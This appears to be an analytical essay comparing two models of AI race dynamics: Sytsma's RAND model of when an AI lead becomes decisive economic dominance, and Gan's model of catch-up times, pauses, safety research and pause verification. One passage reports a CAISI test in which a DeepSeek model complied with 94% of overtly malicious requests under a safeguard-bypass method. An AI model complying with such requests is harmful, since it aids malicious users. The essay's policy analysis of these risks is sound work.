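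### RAND's model of economic dominance

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AI becomes lasting economic dominance. A bloc of countries has a decisive economic advantage if its lead is self-reinforcing and the other bloc can't restore the balance in any relevant period. The advantage is in income, and Sytsma leaves open whether it would bring military or political control.

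The model tracks three gaps between the blocs: the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have for running it. Better AI encourages wider use, which produces experience and data that improve the AI. Better AI and wider use both raise income, which pays for hardware, and more hardware allows still wider use.

When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, two equations determine whether the lead lasts. With T for the technology gap and D for the deployment gap, both measured as logarithms, they are:

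yearly change in T = f × T + m × D

yearly change in D = n × T + g × D

By itself, the technology gap would grow at a yearly rate f, and the gap in use at a rate g. If f is −0.14, the technology gap by itself halves in about five years as the follower imitates the leader. The strength of learning from use is m, and n is how strongly better technology increases use. Both gaps shrink if f + g is below zero and f × g is greater than m × n.

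In one of Sytsma's examples, f and g are both −0.2, so either gap would halve in about three and a half years by itself. But m and n are both 0.9, and their product, 0.81, is far above f × g, which is 0.04. The gaps therefore grow, and eventually double about once a year. If a shortage of hardware limits use, the feedback passes through income and investment instead. With Sytsma's other values for this example, the gaps then take about 4.5 years to double. The shortage slows the leader, but the follower still falls further behind because the leader can afford to relieve the shortage sooner.

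In this model, an intelligence explosion corresponds to a positive f, where the technology gap grows faster as it widens. The lead then always increases.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3 to 24 months. Depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the blocs converged in 20% to 24% of runs, and the leader ended with at least 100 times the follower's income in 39% to 62%. At that point, a leader that invests a tenth of its income in hardware spends at least ten times the follower's entire income on it every year. In the remaining runs, the blocs diverged so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start widened the gap but hardly changed how often the blocs diverged.

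About 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap included an intelligence explosion. Nearly all the others reached it through reinvestment in hardware. According to a newsletter summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took about three years.

These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for f, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew f evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, and that choice alone puts an intelligence explosion in about five eighths of the runs. A narrower or lower range would have produced fewer cases of dominance. The thresholds are more useful than the percentages because they show what someone would have to measure to know whether a lead will last.

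### When a follower should act

Sytsma also tested policies that the follower adopts once the leader's income reaches five times its own. One package slows the leader's technical progress and hardware growth. Its strong form prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. A second package, which limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries, prevented the gap in 19% of the cases without an explosion and 1% of the cases with one.

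Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. In an intelligence explosion, the strong version of the first package worked about 25% of the time if the follower acted early, and its success rate fell quickly with delay. But strength mattered a great deal in the slower cases. At a fivefold gap, the weak version worked in only 30% of them, compared with 93% for the strong version, which worked nearly as well after a moderate delay.

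Both packages also depend on the follower's ability to hold the leader back, which requires control of something the leader needs, such as suppliers or foreign markets. Sytsma didn't test a follower that uses the leader's AI to speed up its own research.

### What the RAND model assumes about access

The model has no separate term for the follower's use of the leader's AI, so f and g have to account for imitation, leaks and trade in AI services. To choose the highest value of f, Sytsma supposed that only the leader had automated AI research and that this quadrupled the speed of its software progress. Sytsma then assumed that half of the gain counted towards technology in general and that a quarter of it survived imitation by the follower, which gives an f of about 0.5.

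Equal access removes the first of these assumptions. The growth equation used earlier shows how much difference this makes. For a small gap between isolated developers with equal compute, f is (λ − β) times the yearly growth rate of software, so it is positive only when r is above 1. With equal access it is −β times the growth rate, which is always negative. If software doubles every six months and λ is 1, the values are:

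| r | f when each uses its own AI | f with equal access |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.39 | −2.77 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

Sytsma's range for f stops at −0.30, so it doesn't come close to covering the catch-up that equal access to the leader's AI would produce. With equal access, an intelligence explosion would narrow the technology gap, and faster progress would narrow it sooner.

The follower could still fall further behind economically. If f is −0.69 and g is −0.2, the gaps widen with m and n at only about 0.4 each. *Decisive Economic Advantage* makes a similar point about DeepSeek, whose efficient models narrowed the capability gap without giving China more chips or wider use of AI.

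The gaps in Sytsma's model can also grow without limit, because the follower's rate of catch-up doesn't improve as it falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if that rate did improve, the gap would approach a large but finite size. The lead also stopped growing in the calculation for a laggard with less compute or weaker AI, where it settled at a fixed ratio of capability.

### How long Gan's leader can halt

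In Gan's model, the laggard is six months behind, but a leader that halted at the start would stay ahead for 12 months. Gan took both figures from an example by the AI Futures Project and chose a spillover rate to fit them, with spillover closing 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. By the end, the same compute produces research ten times as fast.

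Automation by itself reduces the catch-up time only a little. If both sides race at full speed, the catch-up time never drops below 9.9 months. Research becomes far more productive, which makes the laggard faster, but the leader has also moved further ahead. The larger drop described earlier, to 5.7 months after two years of a joint pause, comes from the growth in compute. The drop is almost as large, to 5.8 months, if the intelligence explosion takes 36 months instead of 18.

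The leader has this much room mainly because the laggard does little research of its own. At the same capability and date, the laggard's own research is 13% as fast as the leader's would be at full speed, as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. A leader could put less than 1% of its compute into capability research, rather than the usual half, and still finish first. But the catch-up time would fall almost to zero along the way, so the leader could lose first place if the laggard made one unexpected breakthrough.

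Most of the developers compared earlier are much closer in compute, so the 12-month figure would be a poor guide to how long OpenAI could stop without Google DeepMind passing it.

### Why the two models disagree

Sytsma found that most leads grow, while Gan describes a laggard that would overtake a leader that has halted within a year. Most of the difference comes from their assumptions.

| Assumption | Sytsma | Gan |
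|---|---|---|
| What the model measures | Income, technology, deployment and hardware | AI capability |
| Period | 20 years | 18 months at full speed |
| Time for imitation or spillover to halve the technology gap | 2.3 years at the fastest | 6.5 months |
| AI the follower uses for research | No separate assumption | Its own |
| Growth in compute | Faster for the richer bloc | The same for both |

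The speed of spillover matters most. If Sytsma's technology gap closed at Gan's rate, f would be −1.28, more than four times as strong as Sytsma's fastest catch-up. The example with m and n at 0.9 would still diverge if hardware were plentiful, because m × n (0.81) is greater than f × g (0.26), but it would now converge if hardware were scarce.

Neither model gives the laggard equal access to the leader's AI, and adding it to Gan's model would change little at first. Research productivity depends on capability, and the leader's AI starts out only 14% more productive than the laggard's. The laggard's own research supplies about a fifth of its initial progress, so using the leader's AI would speed up its total progress by less than 3%. Access becomes more valuable later. If the gap reached half of Gan's capability scale, the leader's AI would be 3.2 times as productive as the laggard's.

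Open-weight models have so far followed the frontier by months rather than years, which fits Gan's faster spillover better. But access was fairly open during that period, and this comparison measures capability rather than income.

### How large a lead is decisive

Kokotajlo conjectured that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive if progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as usual. If capability matters rather than time, both ends of this range amount to the same threshold of 30 years of ordinary progress. A 12-month lead reaches it if progress is 30 times as fast as usual, and a 24-month lead if it is 15 times as fast. METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. At that pace, even a 24-month lead contains less than four years of progress at the earlier rate, so Anthropic's target would fall far short of Kokotajlo's threshold unless AI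 progress became much faster.

His threshold is a rough historical analogy about technology in general. Thirty years of progress in AI software wouldn't immediately give a country weapons or factories 30 years ahead of its rival's. A lead might also be overwhelming in one field and small in the others. In a discussion of his review, Kokotajlo suggested that if taking over the world requires many different abilities, uneven leads in each might average out across rivals, though he wasn't sure.

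How long a lead must last depends on how its holder would use it. Anthropic expects that a government could start using a new AI ability for hacking or choosing military targets within weeks, so a one-year lead would be long enough for that. A year would be much too short to build a decisive economic advantage, since even the fastest of Sytsma's simulations took about three years to produce a 100-fold gap in income. For the gap to grow that large, the blocs' technology, hardware and use of AI would all have to keep diverging after the original lead ended.

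A temporary lead may also matter very little. In one of Gan's examples, the leader observes a 36-month pause while the laggard secretly continues. The laggard passes the leader's frozen AI, but after that it has nobody to learn from, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the model's endpoint first, in month 39.6. The laggard's lead is decisive only if the laggard can use it before the leader catches up.

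### Spending a lead on safety

A leader can use its lead to move more slowly and do more safety research. Gan compared several ways of doing this, assuming a 75% chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe if the leader goes at full speed with no rival. The results depend on whether the first developer to finish can end the danger from the other developer, for example by using its AI for defence.

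| Leader's policy while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both continue to the end | Shortest catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% | 9.9 months |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% | 9.9 months |
| 5% for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% | 4.5 months |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% | 0 |
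| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% | 1.5 months |

The probabilities are illustrative, but the comparisons are useful. Taking compute from customers for safety costs the leader revenue without shortening its lead. The 12-month pause removes much more risk but uses up all the time the follower needs to catch up. The monthly ceiling makes matters worse because it slows the leader late, when its AI is most dangerous, and gives the follower time to build an equally dangerous system.

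The third column of the table shows a serious problem for any plan to use a lead for safety work. If the follower later builds the same AI without better safeguards, the leader's pause reduces the chance of catastrophe by only five percentage points. The leader's safety research helps much more if the follower adopts it. If half of the leader's safety progress is passed on, Gan's figure for the chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause falls from 94% to 47%. A leader therefore has reason to publish its safety work even if it keeps its other research secret.

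### Restricting access

Restrictions can lengthen the time available for a pause. In Gan's model, halving the rate of spillover raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip controls might do, raises it to 13.5. If the leader uses all the extra time for safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18% with the reduced spillover and to 24% with the slower follower, assuming that finishing first ends the danger. These calculations leave out the restrictions' downsides.

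Restrictions on distillation and theft reduce spillover. A ban on using the leader's AI for research, like the one Anthropic tried with Fable 5, mainly slows the laggard's own work. Gan's laggard gets most of its progress from spillover, so such a ban would at first delay it only a little. The delay would be longer for a laggard that has plenty of chips and does most of its own research, or once the leader's AI is far better than anything else the laggard can use.

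Restricting access lengthens the leader's lead, but whether it reduces risk depends on how the leader uses the extra time. A leader that keeps going at full speed gets no safety benefit from the longer lead.

### Slowing down together

If both sides pause, neither has to give up its position. In Gan's model, a 12-month mutual pause is only slightly safer than a pause by the leader alone, with a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 29%, assuming the first side to finish ends the danger. But a mutual pause can continue without the follower overtaking the leader. With a 24-month mutual pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7% under the same assumption, and 79% if the first side to finish doesn't end the danger.

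If both sides agree to pause, each must be able to discover a secret restart and respond before it falls too far behind. As both add chips, the catch-up time shrinks, so they need to discover cheating sooner and spend more on monitoring. Under the costs and payoffs Gan chose, an agreement stops being worthwhile when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile through month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which is longer than either period.

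Faster growth in compute shortens the agreement, which lasts only 10.9 months if compute doubles every three months instead of six. A treaty that also froze the number of chips would stop the catch-up time from shrinking in this model, though inspectors would have to find secret data centres as well as secret training runs.

Agreements are harder between equals because neither has a lead to protect it. If both have the same capability and compute, a country that secretly restarts is immediately ahead. The other can safely wait for evidence only if a small lead isn't decisive. With Gan's costs, an agreement can start only if dominating requires a lead of at least 6.9 months. The low end of Kokotajlo's range, 0.3 years (3.6 months), would rule one out. If the necessary lead is 12 months, the agreement lasts just over a year.

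### Concentrated or shared capability

Anthropic wants democracies to have a large lead because it expects the country that builds the best AI to shape the rules for its use. It also argues that a close race would push developers to release models before testing them properly, and that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. When CAISI tested a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models.

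These are reasons to worry about a Chinese lead, but they don't show that a US lead would end the race. The leading US companies are only a few months apart, so each would still face pressure from the others. A 24-month national lead gives them time for safety work only if they slow down together or their government makes them.

The argument for sharing capability is based on what a dominant power could do. Anthropic warns that AI could free governments from depending on people to carry out surveillance and repression. Its warning is about authoritarian governments, but an elected government or a company with a decisive lead would also have fewer people who could refuse its orders. To avoid this kind of imbalance, Howard proposed restricting only the leader. Sytsma takes no position on whether dominance would be good, because that depends on who has it, how they use it and what alternatives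 it removes.

Sharing the AI also gives more developers the chance to cause a catastrophe and leaves each of them less time to respond to a rival's secret advance. A concentrated lead is safer in these respects, but only if its holder uses it cautiously. In Gan's full-speed race, the leader's own AI accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk. Removing the follower would lower the total only to 75% if the leader kept the same speed.
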